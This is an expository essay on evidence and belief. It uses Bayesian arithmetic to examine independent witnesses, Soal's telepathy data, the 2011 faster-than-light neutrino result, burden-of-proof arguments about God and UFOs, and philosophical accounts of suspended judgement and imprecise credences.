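Several witnesses can establish something very improbable, though a single witness rarely can. Babbage considered witnesses who are each wrong one time in 100 and have no connection with each other. The probability that two of them are both wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the probability that six are all wrong is one in a million million, which is a fifth of the probability he gave for a resurrection. He concluded that if witnesses are independent and tell the truth more often than not, some finite number of them can establish any miracle. The Marquis de Condorcet had proved a related theorem about juries in 1785. If the members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right.

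Earman shows that the witnesses need not even be right more often than wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a witness reports the event if it happened, and *q* the probability of the same report if it did not. If *N* witnesses are independent and equally good,

posterior odds = prior odds × (*p*/*q*)ᴺ

All that matters is that *p* is greater than *q*. A witness who reports a miracle 90 per cent of the time when it happens, and 60 per cent of the time when it doesn't, is a very poor one, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. But 46 such witnesses together would overcome odds of 100 million to 1 against the miracle.

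The more reliable the witnesses, the fewer are needed to overcome low prior odds. Suppose that each is certain to report the event if it happened and has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting it if it did not. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 100. If the prior odds are 1 to 100 million, four independent reports multiply them by 100 × 100 × 100 × 100, which makes the odds even.

This calculation assumes that the witnesses are completely independent. Now allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that they share a source of error, such as a rumour, a conjuring trick or a faulty instrument, that would make all of them report the event even though it did not happen. The probability of four false reports is then

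0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01⁴ = 0.00100001

and the combined likelihood ratio is just under 1,000, not 100 million.

| Number of witnesses | Combined ratio if fully independent | Posterior odds | Combined ratio with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared error | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 to 1 million | 91 | 1 to 1.1 million |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 to 10,000 | 909 | 1 to 110,000 |
| 4 | 100 million | 1 to 1 | 1,000 | 1 to 100,000 |
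| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹² to 1 | 1,000 | 1 to 100,000 |

The third witness adds little and the rest add almost nothing. The possibility of invented data likewise limited how strongly the bracelet trial could support its claim, however many patients it recruited. Once another witness would add so little, looking for the shared error, and perhaps ruling it out, is more useful than finding one.

Babbage knew that his argument depended on the witnesses being independent, and said that nobody had yet collected the facts needed to calculate the risk of collusion. Earman meets the same problem with people who say aliens abducted them. He accepts the mathematics of multiple testimony but does not believe these witnesses, even though there are many of them. He points out that their similar depictions of their captors may all come from films and television. He also thinks collective hysteria can make reports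 of religious miracles and abductions so unreliable that *p* is no greater than *q*, though he calls this a personal opinion that would take careful research to establish.

### Jaynes and the telepathy experiment

A laboratory can rule out luck far more thoroughly than a crowd of witnesses can, but the possibility of error or fraud still limits how strongly its results can support a claim. The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained why in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), using experiments that the British parapsychologist Samuel Soal carried out in the 1940s with Gloria Stewart. Somebody looked at one of five cards, and Stewart, who could not see it, tried to name it. She was right in 9,410 of 37,100 attempts, or 25.4 per cent. Chance alone would have produced about 7,420 correct answers.

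Stewart's score was nearly 26 standard deviations above the score expected by chance, and the probability of getting exactly that score by luck is about 3 in 10¹³⁹. If her true rate of success was 25.4 per cent, the probability of the same score is about 0.005. The likelihood ratio favouring that rate over luck is more than 10¹³⁶, which would outweigh any prior a person could seriously hold. Jaynes still did not believe that Stewart was telepathic.

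He was not being dogmatic, because although the score ruled out guessing, telepathy was not the only explanation left. As with the horse Lady Wonder, there were others: cheating by Stewart or the experimenters, cues that gave the cards away, and mistakes in recording.

If telepathy and these forms of error and fraud predict the data equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and their relative odds do not change. Suppose a reader starts with a credence of one in a million in telepathy, 1 per cent in some undetected error or fraud, and nearly 99 per cent in luck. Once the score rules out luck, telepathy becomes 100 times more probable but still has only 1 chance in 10,000, while error or fraud rises from 1 per cent to 99.99 per cent. Another million guesses under the same conditions would not make telepathy any more probable, because luck has already been ruled out.

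A defender of telepathy might object that fraud can explain any result and so predicts none in particular. A cheat could indeed have chosen any score, so the fraud hypothesis gives a low probability to exactly 25.4 per cent, but no theory of telepathy predicts that figure either. The objection is stronger against a critic who never says how probable fraud is, or what would make it less probable, because no experiment could change that critic's mind.

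In 1955 the chemist George Price used Hume's argument to claim in *Science* that fraud was a better explanation of Soal's results than telepathy. He had no direct evidence that anyone had cheated, and in 1972 he published an apology. In 1978 Betty Markwick examined the records of Soal's earlier experiments with another subject, Basil Shackleton. She found extra digits inserted in the lists of targets, most of which coincided with correct guesses. Without them, the scores fell to about the level of chance. Her findings make Soal's word a poor reason to believe the Stewart data, though they do not prove that he tampered with those data too.

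### How the same data can drive people apart

With enough evidence, the two investigators who drew balls from an urn would come to agree, because they already agreed on how probable each draw was under a given hypothesis. People who disagree about a source's honesty don't agree on how probable its reports are under each hypothesis, so the same evidence can push their opinions apart. The table compares the reader from the last example with another who trusts the experimenters more and is more inclined to believe in telepathy.

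| Explanation | Trusting reader, before | Trusting reader, after | Sceptical reader, before | Sceptical reader, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 98.9% | almost 0 | 99% | almost 0 |
| Telepathy | 1% | 91% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Error or fraud | 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 99.99% |

At first both readers are about 99 per cent sure that Stewart will do no better than chance. After seeing the results, one is fairly confident of telepathy and the other is almost certain that something went wrong. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. They already disagreed about whether telepathy was more probable than fraud, but this hardly mattered while both expected Stewart to score at chance.

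In an example from Jaynes, two people are each 90 per cent confident that a drug is safe when a campaigner announces on television that it is dangerous. Both think he would certainly say this about a dangerous drug, but they disagree about how likely he is to say it about a safe one. One puts the probability at 1 per cent, and ends up only 8 per cent confident that the drug is safe. The other puts it at 99 per cent, and remains 90 per cent confident. Someone who thought the campaigner was more likely to attack a safe drug than a dangerous one, perhaps because a competitor was paying him, would become more confident that the drug was safe.

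An experiment can bring such people to agree only if it produces results that one explanation predicts and the other does not. For telepathy, that means keeping the targets from anyone who could pass them on, having separate people record the guesses and the targets, and letting a critic run the test. George Price proposed a committee of twelve sceptics and a procedure that would prevent fraud as long as one of them was honest. Suppose telepathy, if real, would certainly produce a success under such controls, but error or fraud would have only a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. One success would raise the sceptical reader's odds on telepathy from 1:10,000 to 1:100, and another by an unconnected team would make them even. A failure would count heavily against telepathy, unless its defenders had said that the presence of sceptics suppresses it. A failure would then prove little, but they would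 find a success harder to explain.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Physicists faced a similar choice of explanations in September 2011. The OPERA experiment at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory was timing neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, sent 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The difference was about six standard deviations, which chance would produce roughly once in a billion tries. But a great deal of evidence supports the theory of relativity, in which nothing can accelerate past the speed of light. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had also reached Earth within hours of its light. If they had outpaced light by the same proportion as OPERA's neutrinos seemed to, they would have arrived about four years early.

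Most physicists therefore suspected a hidden mistake, and the OPERA team asked others to help find one. That autumn the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of particles and got almost the same result. This ruled out an error from the shape of the original pulses, but the second measurement used the same clocks, so any fault in the timing system would have affected both results.

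Early in 2012 the team found a loose fibre-optic connection that had delayed a timing signal, making the neutrinos seem to arrive early. They also found a clock fault that had a smaller, opposite effect. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory with its own timing equipment, measured neutrinos from the same beam and found that they had not travelled faster than light. By July OPERA had corrected its figure, and the remaining difference from the speed of light was smaller than the uncertainty of the measurement.

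## Disbelief as the default

Physicists who doubted that neutrinos had traveled faster than light had a century of evidence for relativity. Many untested claims have no comparable evidence against them. Some philosophers hold that we should disbelieve these claims too, and that anyone who makes one must give others a reason to change their minds. They developed this position mainly in arguments about God, but the same reasoning applies to claims about remedies and psychic powers.

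### Russell, Flew and Scriven

In 1952 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to detect, orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove the claim, but Russell thought it would be nonsense to say that doubting it was therefore wrong. *Default Agnosticism* (2021), a defence of suspending judgement about God, traces a common argument for atheism to this passage. The argument is that if we suspend judgement about God for lack of evidence, we must also suspend it about teapots in space.

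Flew (1972), in *The Presumption of Atheism*, argued that the burden of proof in debates about God lies with the believer. He compared this to the presumption of innocence, which sets a court's starting point without assuming that the accused is innocent. The prosecutor may be certain of guilt, and often proves it. Flew also pointed out that officials who ask welfare applicants to prove they qualify are not assuming that most applicants are cheats. Similarly, a regulator can demand a trial from the company that sells the migraine bracelet without calling the bracelet useless.

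Despite his title, Flew did not recommend disbelief. He used "atheist" for anyone who is not a theist, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* collects definitions on which an atheist denies that God exists. Flew says that without grounds for belief, the only reasonable positions are agnosticism and atheism in his weak sense. He defends this as a policy for people who want knowledge, since a claim to know something needs grounds. Odoj (2014), in *Is "The Presumption of Atheism" in Fact a Neutral Procedure?*, objects that how much evidence a belief needs depends on the believer's circumstances. Flew had already partly agreed, saying that a general whose reliable scouts report enemy tanks in a town is right to believe them, even if the tanks have left. But he was asking what the evidence establishes, not what a particular person can sensibly believe.

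The philosopher Michael Scriven went further in *Primary Philosophy* (1966). He wrote, "Atheism is obligatory in the absence of any evidence for God's existence," and compared God to Santa Claus, about whom the right attitude is disbelief rather than suspended judgement. According to the summary in Queensborough Community College's *Philosophy of Religion*, Scriven applied this rule to claims that are "wholly unfounded", meaning those with no evidence and "no general considerations" in their favour.

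The new migraine pill described earlier had no trial behind it, but it acted on the same target as drugs that already work. That counts as a general consideration in its favour, and the bracelet has none. Under Scriven's rule, we should therefore disbelieve the claim for the bracelet but not the one for the pill, whereas plain disbelief by default would reject both. But we can apply the rule only by judging how well each claim fits what we already know.

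### Testing the argument

The argument from teapots and Santa Claus has four steps:

1. Nobody has disproved the teapot or Santa Claus.
2. It is still reasonable to disbelieve in them, and unreasonable to suspend judgement.
3. Only the lack of evidence for them could justify this disbelief.
4. So a lack of evidence for something is enough to justify disbelieving in it.

Few people object to disbelief in Santa Claus, and McGinn notes in *Why I am an Atheist* that most sensible people accept many claims that something does not exist. Some critics reply that nobody can prove a negative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism* answers that this objection requires certainty, a standard that would also forbid us to believe that the dodo is extinct and leave us agnostic about whether invisible elves with sticky shoes cause gravity.

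The argument is wrong that only a lack of evidence could justify the disbelief. There is plenty of evidence against Santa Claus, since parents buy the presents and reindeer cannot fly. In the Queensborough summary, Scriven himself says that belief in Santa's powers goes against the evidence. There was also evidence against the teapot, because teapots are made in potteries and in 1952 nobody had launched anything into orbit around the sun. The examples show that disbelief can be reasonable without strict disproof, but not that a lack of evidence alone can justify it.

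In *Weak Agnosticism Defended*, Oppy gives the agnostic a counterexample, which is again the puzzle of the fair lottery. If having no evidence that a ticket will win were enough for disbelief, we would have to disbelieve, of every ticket, that it will win, while knowing that one of them will. Oppy also discusses the philosopher Robert McLaughlin's claim that a three-headed hippogriff (part eagle, part horse) lives on the fifth planet of the star Vega. If the speaker admits to having no grounds for this claim, listeners lose any reason to accept it, but the admission gives them no reason to deny it, though they may well have other reasons to think it very unlikely.

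Having a very low credence that each ticket will win avoids the lottery puzzle, but that credence comes from knowing how many tickets there are. We also cannot decide which side of a question to disbelieve from missing evidence alone. We have no evidence about whether the number of people now alive is odd or even, and we would contradict ourselves if we disbelieved both possibilities.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

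Failing to find evidence does count against a claim if we should have expected to find some. Let *d* be the probability that a search turns up evidence if the claim is true, and *f* the probability that it turns up the same kind of evidence if the claim is false. When the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*)

The odds fall only if *d* is greater than *f*, and they fall furthest when *d* is close to 1.

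Suppose biologists think there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an unknown species of ape lives in a certain valley. For simplicity, suppose too that no search would produce convincing evidence of an ape that was not there, so *f* is 0. The effect of finding nothing then depends only on how good the search was.

| Search that finds nothing | Chance of finding the apes if they exist | Likelihood ratio | Probability that they exist afterwards |
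|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks | 0% | 1 | 20% |
| One walker spends an afternoon there | 2% | 0.98 | 19.7% |
| A small team spends a month there | 50% | 0.5 | 11% |
| Cameras cover the valley for a year | 90% | 0.1 | 2.4% |

"There is no evidence of apes in the valley" is true in every row, but only the last two rows give much reason to change one's mind. A second year of filming without a sighting would lower the probability to about 0.25 per cent if its chance of detecting apes were independent of the first year's result. It would lower it less if the first year failed because apes avoid cameras.

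Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, call an experiment "impotent" if it could never detect its target, because no result from it can change the odds. They also show why it is hard to refute the claim that something happens *somewhere*. They suppose that a phenomenon occurs in an unknown fraction of cases, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally probable beforehand. If a perfect test of one case finds nothing, the odds that the phenomenon exists only halve. After *N* such failures, the odds are 1/(*N* + 1) of their original value, so it takes nine failures to cut them to a tenth.

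The claim that some people can sense the future has this form. By Kipping and Wright's formula, it would become ten times less likely if nine people took a perfect test and all failed. But if only one person in a million is supposed to have the ability, nine failures among people chosen at random are almost no evidence against the claim. Testing people who say they have the ability is more useful, because a failure is strong evidence against that person's own claim.

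Pigliucci and Boudry use the same principle to distinguish gaps in the fossil record from the failure to detect *qi*, the energy that is supposed to flow through the body in acupuncture theory. Creationists point to species that evolution predicts but whose fossils nobody has found. But fossils form only in rare conditions. If only one species in 1,000 left a fossil that we could expect to find by now, a missing fossil would have a probability of 99.9 per cent even if the species had existed. The likelihood ratio would be 0.999, which barely changes the odds. An energy that affects health ought to have physical effects, and Pigliucci and Boudry think that medical science would surely have discovered them. If there was a 99 per cent chance of detecting qi if it existed, the failure to find it divides the odds that it exists by 100.

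Pigliucci and Boudry accept an explanation for missing evidence only if it has independent support. Palaeontologists can explain why most animals leave no fossils, because geologists can study how fossils form without assuming that any particular missing species existed. A defender of qi can also say that instruments cannot detect it, but the only reason to think so is that nobody has detected it. The failure to find qi counts against the traditional explanation of acupuncture, but needles might still work in some other way, and Pigliucci and Boudry allow that acupuncture may have some limited benefit.

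Several philosophers have tried to turn this principle into a rule for disbelief. Michael Martin's conditions, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include that we would expect evidence if the thing existed and that people have thoroughly searched the places where it would appear. Thomas Morris similarly says that we should deny that something exists only if its existence would probably have given us evidence. P. J. McGrath objected that this would make us agnostic about elves, leprechauns and the gods of ancient Greece. *Default Agnosticism* partly defends Morris, since the Greek gods would probably have left some sign. But the hippogriff near Vega is a good counterexample to his rule. Nobody on Earth would have evidence of it even if it existed, yet hardly anyone would call it an open question, so its probability must have been low before any search.

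### The evidential burden of proof

Pigliucci and Boudry assign the evidential burden of proof to the side whose claim is initially less plausible, regardless of the consequences of a mistake. They reject the popular rule that the burden falls on whoever makes the positive claim, because anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one. Flew had conceded this too. A debating society can propose either that God exists or that it "takes its stand for positive atheism", and both motions are positive claims.

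Sometimes the side making the negative claim clearly carries the burden of proof. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of people who deny that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in concentration camps. Historians make the positive claim, but they have already supplied the evidence, so the deniers must now explain it away. The burden can also move. It was once reasonable to ask climate scientists for stronger evidence that people were warming the planet, but after they supplied it, the burden fell on those who disagreed.

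This account needs a way to decide whose claim starts out less plausible. Thousands of reported sightings might convince a ufologist that any unexplained light in the sky is probably an alien craft. His beliefs may be consistent, so applying Bayes' rule alone cannot correct him. Pigliucci and Boudry therefore want to base priors on the consensus of relevant experts. Most astronomers, they say, think it quite plausible that life exists elsewhere but extremely improbable that aliens have crossed the vast distances to Earth.

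The obvious objection is that ufologists are experts on UFOs, and most of them believe in alien visits. Astrologers and acupuncturists could say something similar about their fields. Pigliucci and Boudry answer that these groups have not persuaded the rest of the scientific community of their expertise, so the relevant experts are those already inside "the established club". They deny that this makes truth a matter of social standing, but it does let the club's members decide who may join. A better answer is to look for successes that outsiders can check. Astronomers predict eclipses years ahead, and anyone can see whether they were right. Ufologists have no comparable record. Expert agreement is useful because it usually reflects evidence that most people have no time to examine, and it deserves less weight when the experts cannot say what that evidence is.

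Sceptics do not have to explain every strange report. Pigliucci and Boudry say that at most a tenth of UFO sightings, and probably far fewer, remain unidentified after investigation. Some would remain unidentified even if no alien had ever visited, because witnesses forget details and investigators run out of time and money. A few unsolved cases are therefore only weak evidence for alien visits.

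Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, applies Sagan's maxim to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Many of its members believe that humanity faces a very high risk of catastrophe, that this risk may soon fall dramatically, and that AI and the world economy may grow extremely fast. Thorstad says that most observers find these claims extraordinary and that a few suggestive arguments are not enough to support them. He criticises the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects the view that people should distrust their own reasoning whenever it departs from the majority's. In the same spirit, one can reply to Thorstad that observers' surprise is not itself evidence against a claim. AI has also advanced faster since 2023 than most forecasters expected, so the claim that it may grow extremely fast now needs less further support.

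### Low is not zero

The burden of proof can be heavy, but it must be possible to meet. Nobody can meet it if the other side starts with a prior of exactly zero, because no evidence can change that prior. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

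A prior can satisfy Cromwell's rule and still be almost impossible to overcome with evidence. Suppose somebody gives the bracelet one chance in 10³⁰ of working. If the risk of fraud again limits each trial's likelihood ratio to 1,000, it would take ten successful trials with no shared source of error to bring the odds to even. Someone who claims to have an open mind but sets the prior this low should be able to justify it.

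One way to check is to name in advance a result that would be convincing. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest a televised alien visit to the United Nations headquarters. They think this would force a sceptic to accept alien visits even if physicists still had no idea how anyone could travel so far.

### Why detailed claims start lower

The hippogriff near Vega is improbable partly because the claim is so specific. The philosopher Robin Le Poidevin, whose view *Default Agnosticism* describes, says that the more possibilities a claim rules out, the lower its prior. This follows from the rule for two claims A and B:

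P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Adding claim B to claim A can never make the whole more probable than A alone, because no probability is greater than 1. A generous estimate might put the chance of life on the planet at 1 in 10 and, if there is life, the chance of large animals at 1 in 10. If there are large animals, the chance that one is part eagle and part horse might be 1 in 1,000, and if so, the chance that it has three heads might be 1 in 10,000. Multiplying these figures gives the hippogriff one chance in a billion. The effect is easier to miss when every part sounds likely. A theory with ten parts, each 90 per cent probable given the ones before it, has only a 35 per cent chance of being entirely right.

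Pigliucci and Boudry use this reasoning to explain the appeal of Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than we need. The claim that the bracelet relieves migraine by redirecting qi cannot be more probable than the claim that it relieves migraine somehow. If qi does not help explain the evidence, we do not need to assume it. But strong evidence can quickly overcome the disadvantage of a complicated theory when simpler ones cannot explain what people observe.

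McLaughlin used a stronger version of the razor to reject the hippogriff outright. He said he adopted it for practical reasons, but *Default Agnosticism* raises the objection that practical benefits do not show that a claim is false. A weaker version forbids only *asserting* that unnecessary things exist, which leaves us agnostic about hippogriffs. The rule for combining probabilities supports a position between these two, since each added part lowers the credence by an amount that depends on how probable that part is.

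The argument compares a detailed claim with a vaguer version of the same claim, so it does not show that saying something exists is always riskier than saying it doesn't. Pigliucci and Boudry call that use of the razor "facile". Le Poidevin similarly thinks the bare claim that some being is the ultimate cause of the universe and the source of love and morality is no more specific than its denial. Believers lower the prior probability of their view when they add details about that being, as do atheists when they add details about what caused the universe instead.

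Denying one detailed claim is also much safer than denying a whole class of them. Suppose there are 1,000 untested remedies, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working. The probability that none of them works is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Someone who disbelieves in each remedy is very likely to be right about any one of them, but will probably be wrong about at least one.

### The cost of general disbelief

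Someone who disbelieves everything avoids being fooled but misses much that is true. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) examined whether people more often believe false news or doubt true news. They combined 303 results from 67 articles, in which 194,438 participants in 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found to be false.

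People were good at telling true news from false, rating true items 1.12 standard deviations higher for accuracy. They were also slightly better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 (inaccurate) to 1 (accurate), before weighting studies by size, false items averaged 0.36 and true ones 0.60, so ratings were 0.36 too high for false items and 0.40 too low for true ones. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to increase belief in true news than to reduce belief in false news.

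This distrust was uneven. Participants were too sceptical of news that favoured the other political side, but showed no clear sign of the same bias towards news that favoured their own. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* describes a separate analysis of 31 American studies, which found that partisan bias and familiarity both made people more inclined to call news true. Someone who claims to disbelieve by default may therefore apply the rule mainly to unwelcome claims.

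The news in these studies was mostly about politics, COVID-19 and other everyday subjects, so the results do not show that people are too sceptical of telepathy. Thompson and Radell's readers, who gave telepathic dieting nearly an even chance before seeing any result, were not sceptical enough. But a general warning to believe less would be a poor remedy for them. Suppose a reader believes 1,000 reports, 950 of them true, and a warning leads her to reject one in ten regardless of content. She would avoid about 5 false beliefs and lose about 95 true ones.

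## Suspending judgement

If the same reader suspended judgement about all 1,000 reports, she would have no false beliefs about them, but she would give up 950 true ones. Suspending judgement is therefore a poor policy for ordinary news. It looks better for miracle cures, since few of them work, and a person who suspends judgement does not have to call a remedy useless before anyone has tested it.

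### Ways of being neutral

People who have never considered a question, like the cavemen in Friedman's example, have not suspended judgement about it. *Suspension of Judgment, Rationality's Competition, and the Reach of the Epistemic* describes suspension as a reaction that can be rational or irrational.

Being in doubt about *whether* something is true comes closer to suspending judgement, and Guilielmo argues that the two are the same state. People can reach it in two ways. Kate looks at a photograph of a crowd and has no reason to think that the number of people is odd, or that it is even. Edmund sees a figure in a shop window and has equally good reasons to think it is a man and to think it is a dummy. Scholastic philosophers called Kate's state negative doubt and Edmund's positive doubt.

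Raleigh, in *Suspending is Believing*, points out that a person can give a lottery ticket an extremely low chance and still suspend judgement about whether it is the winner. He thinks suspending judgement means believing that one cannot yet tell. If so, a person could give the bracelet one chance in 1,000 and still suspend judgement, because no trial has settled the matter. Suspending judgement in this sense does not compete with weighing prior plausibility.

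Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, asks why anyone would adopt a neutral attitude when having no belief would respect poor evidence just as well. She answers that suspending judgement keeps a question open. She argues that people suspend judgement about a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. To inquire, they must aim to answer the question and be alert to information that would help, but they need not be interviewing witnesses or running trials. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, compares this to curiosity, which need not lead to any action.

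One of Friedman's arguments uses the question of what colour Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari was. Once a person realises that Jefferson had no Ferrari, it makes no sense to inquire into its colour or to suspend judgement about it. Friedman thinks the best explanation is that suspending judgement involves inquiring.

Masny (2020), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, replies that the same reasoning would show that every inquirer is curious, since it makes just as little sense to be curious about the Ferrari. But a weary, mildly depressed detective can investigate a bicycle theft conscientiously without being curious about who did it. Masny denies that suspending judgement entails inquiring, but agrees with Friedman that people who suspend judgement intend to reach a verdict. They disagree about hopeless questions. Friedman thinks that detectives who have exhausted every lead can still properly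 suspend judgement, whereas Masny thinks that intending to answer a question one believes unanswerable makes no more sense than intending to jump across the English Channel.

McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, suggests that philosophers have been using one name for several different things.

| State | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agnosticism | Confidence too low for belief and too high for disbelief | The evidence about which of two goalkeepers is better is evenly balanced |
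| Refraining from judgement | Deliberately not forming a judgement | A friend asks about the goalkeepers, and you decide that you don't know and drop the subject |
| Suspending judgement | Putting off judgement until later, or until some condition holds | A tired employee leaves a choice between insurance plans until the morning |
| Inquiring attitude | Aiming to find out the answer | A detective wants to know who committed a crime |

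Different reasons justify putting off judgement and being agnostic. Suppose a patient has had suspicious skin spots several times, and they have always been harmless. Now more spots have appeared, and a conclusive test result will arrive in a few days. That is a good reason to put off judgement, but not to be less confident today that the spots are harmless. Now suppose an official is about to destroy the only record of whether a political leader ordered a prisoner's torture. Putting off judgement is pointless because the evidence will never be better, but if the record leaves the chances at about 50 per cent, agnosticism is still the right response.

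This distinction makes suspending judgement about the bracelet much less appealing. The lack of a trial is a good reason to postpone a final verdict, but it does not show that the bracelet has close to an even chance of working.

### The arguments from balance and from safety

The oldest argument for suspending judgement by default comes from the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics, whom we know mainly through Sextus Empiricus. They collected opposing considerations on a question until the two sides seemed equally convincing, and then found they could accept neither. In a passage Friedman quotes, Sextus says that some schools think they have found the truth and others that nobody can grasp it, while the sceptics "are still investigating".

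Answering an objection does not make the two sides equally strong. If someone objected that nobody knows how a metal band could stop a migraine, a Pyrrhonist might answer that doctors have used some drugs for years before learning how they worked. But far more useless remedies than useful drugs have had no known mechanism, so this answer weakens the objection only slightly. A clever speaker could also argue that lead will float in the air tomorrow. McGrath describes the Pyrrhonists' techniques as ways to resist the temptation to judge. They are useful for that, but they do not measure the strength of evidence.

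Suspending judgement also seems to carry no risk of error, since a person who gives no answer cannot give a wrong one. But the American philosopher William James pointed out that people want to gain truths as well as avoid falsehoods. Chakravartty (2015) explains in *Suspension of Belief and Epistemologies of Science* that James held that reason does not dictate how much risk to take, and that people's choices reflect their temperaments. If James is right, a cautious person may suspend judgement where a bolder one believes, but cannot call the bolder one irrational.

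Suspending judgement can also produce error if it is expressed as a number. Weather forecasters often measure a forecast's error by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A credence of 0.5 that a remedy works scores 0.25 whether or not it works. If one miracle cure in 1,000 works, a person who gives each a credence of 0.001 has an average score of about 0.001, an error 250 times smaller.

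A person can also suspend judgement for bad reasons. McGrath gives the example of a politician who puts off judgement on climate change to avoid pressure to act against donors' wishes. Even an honest person can be unreasonable in suspending judgement if background knowledge already bears on the claim. Scriven made this complaint about people who would suspend judgement about Santa Claus. Nobody has studied the bracelet, but there is plenty of evidence about metal, nerves and similar products, and a person who waits for a trial before forming any view ignores all of it.

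### A credence of one half

The most common way to express suspended judgement as a number is a credence of 0.5. Suppose one seller says that the bracelet relieves migraine only by releasing traces of metal into the skin, another that it does so only by pressing on a nerve, and another that it does so only by redirecting qi. At most one of them is right. If a person gives each explanation a credence of 0.5, the total is 1.5, but the probabilities of incompatible claims cannot add up to more than 1.

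The principle of indifference is an obvious repair, but its result depends on how one lists the possibilities. It says to divide credence equally among possibilities when there is no more reason to expect one than another. The bracelet therefore has a one-half chance of working if the list is "works" and "does not work", but a three-quarters chance if the list is the three mechanisms and "does not work", since each gets a quarter. A seller who invented 99 mechanisms could raise the figure to 99 per cent.

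Philosophers call this the partition problem. Vallinder illustrates it in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* with an urn of 100 marbles whose colours are unknown. Dividing the possibilities into black and not black gives a 1 in 2 chance of drawing a black marble, but dividing them among the eleven basic colour words in English gives a 1 in 11 chance.

Quantities cause the same trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of ice in clouds, which stays there for less time the faster it falls. Suppose the time is 1 divided by the speed, and we know only that the speed is between 1 and 2 units. If we spread our credence evenly over the possible speeds, there is a 50 per cent chance that the speed is below 1.5, but the chance rises to about 67 per cent if we spread it evenly over the possible times.

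Raleigh repeats another objection, which comes from Friedman. A person who gives each of ten unrelated miracle cures an even chance of working must be about 99.9 per cent sure (1 − 0.5¹⁰) that at least one works. But someone who suspends judgement about each cure would presumably also want to suspend judgement about whether any of them works.

### A range from 0 to 1

Some philosophers represent suspension with a range of credences, called an imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee. Each member has an exact credence and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the person has a definite opinion only when all the members agree. With no evidence, it seems natural to include every member whose credence is strictly between 0 and 1. The members then disagree, so the person has no definite opinion about whether the bracelet works.

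Unfortunately, it can never form one. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard (2013) imagines an urn in which either all the marbles are green or only one in ten is. Somebody draws a marble and puts it back four billion times, and it is green every time. Anyone should now be confident that all the marbles in the urn are green. But the committee's range stays the same, because however strong the evidence is, some members started low enough to remain unconvinced. This problem is called belief inertia. The table shows how evidence with a likelihood ratio of one million affects a few members of the committee.

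| Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.999% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million trillion | 1 in a trillion |

In general, a member who is to end up with credence *r* after evidence with a likelihood ratio of *L* must start at

*r* ÷ (*r* + *L*(1 − *r*))

If *r* is strictly between 0 and 1, so is this starting point, and the range therefore still includes every such value after the evidence arrives. Only evidence that completely rules out one side can change this, as a single white marble would in Rinard's urn. A medical trial cannot, because a useless remedy always has some chance of passing.

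The full range also prevents obvious comparisons. Rinard describes an urn with 999,999 green marbles and one white one, and a mystery urn of marbles whose colours nobody knows. We should clearly be more confident of drawing green from the urn that is nearly all green. But some committee members are even more confident of drawing green from the mystery urn, so the committee cannot agree. Similarly, a person with the full range for the bracelet cannot say that it is less likely to work than the new migraine pill.

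The philosopher James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, accepts belief inertia for a coin of unknown bias. In a passage Vallinder quotes, Joyce says that if you know nothing about the bias, you also know nothing about how the results of tosses should change your opinions. Vallinder answers that the problem would extend beyond coins, because if the committee must include every credence that the evidence does not exclude, the range stays at its widest for any claim that the evidence neither proves nor refutes.

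### Narrower ranges

Learning becomes possible again if the range excludes credences near 0 and 1. Suppose the committee's credences in the bracelet run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A positive trial with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise them to between 0.1 and 9 per cent, and evidence with a ratio of 100,000 to between 91 and 99.9 per cent. But someone has to justify the upper limit of 1 in 100. The justification will be about metal, nerves and the record of similar products, so it is a judgement of prior plausibility.

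Rinard adds that any exact endpoint is arbitrary, since a slightly different number would work equally well. She suggests using a range to rule out the numbers outside it without saying anything about those inside.

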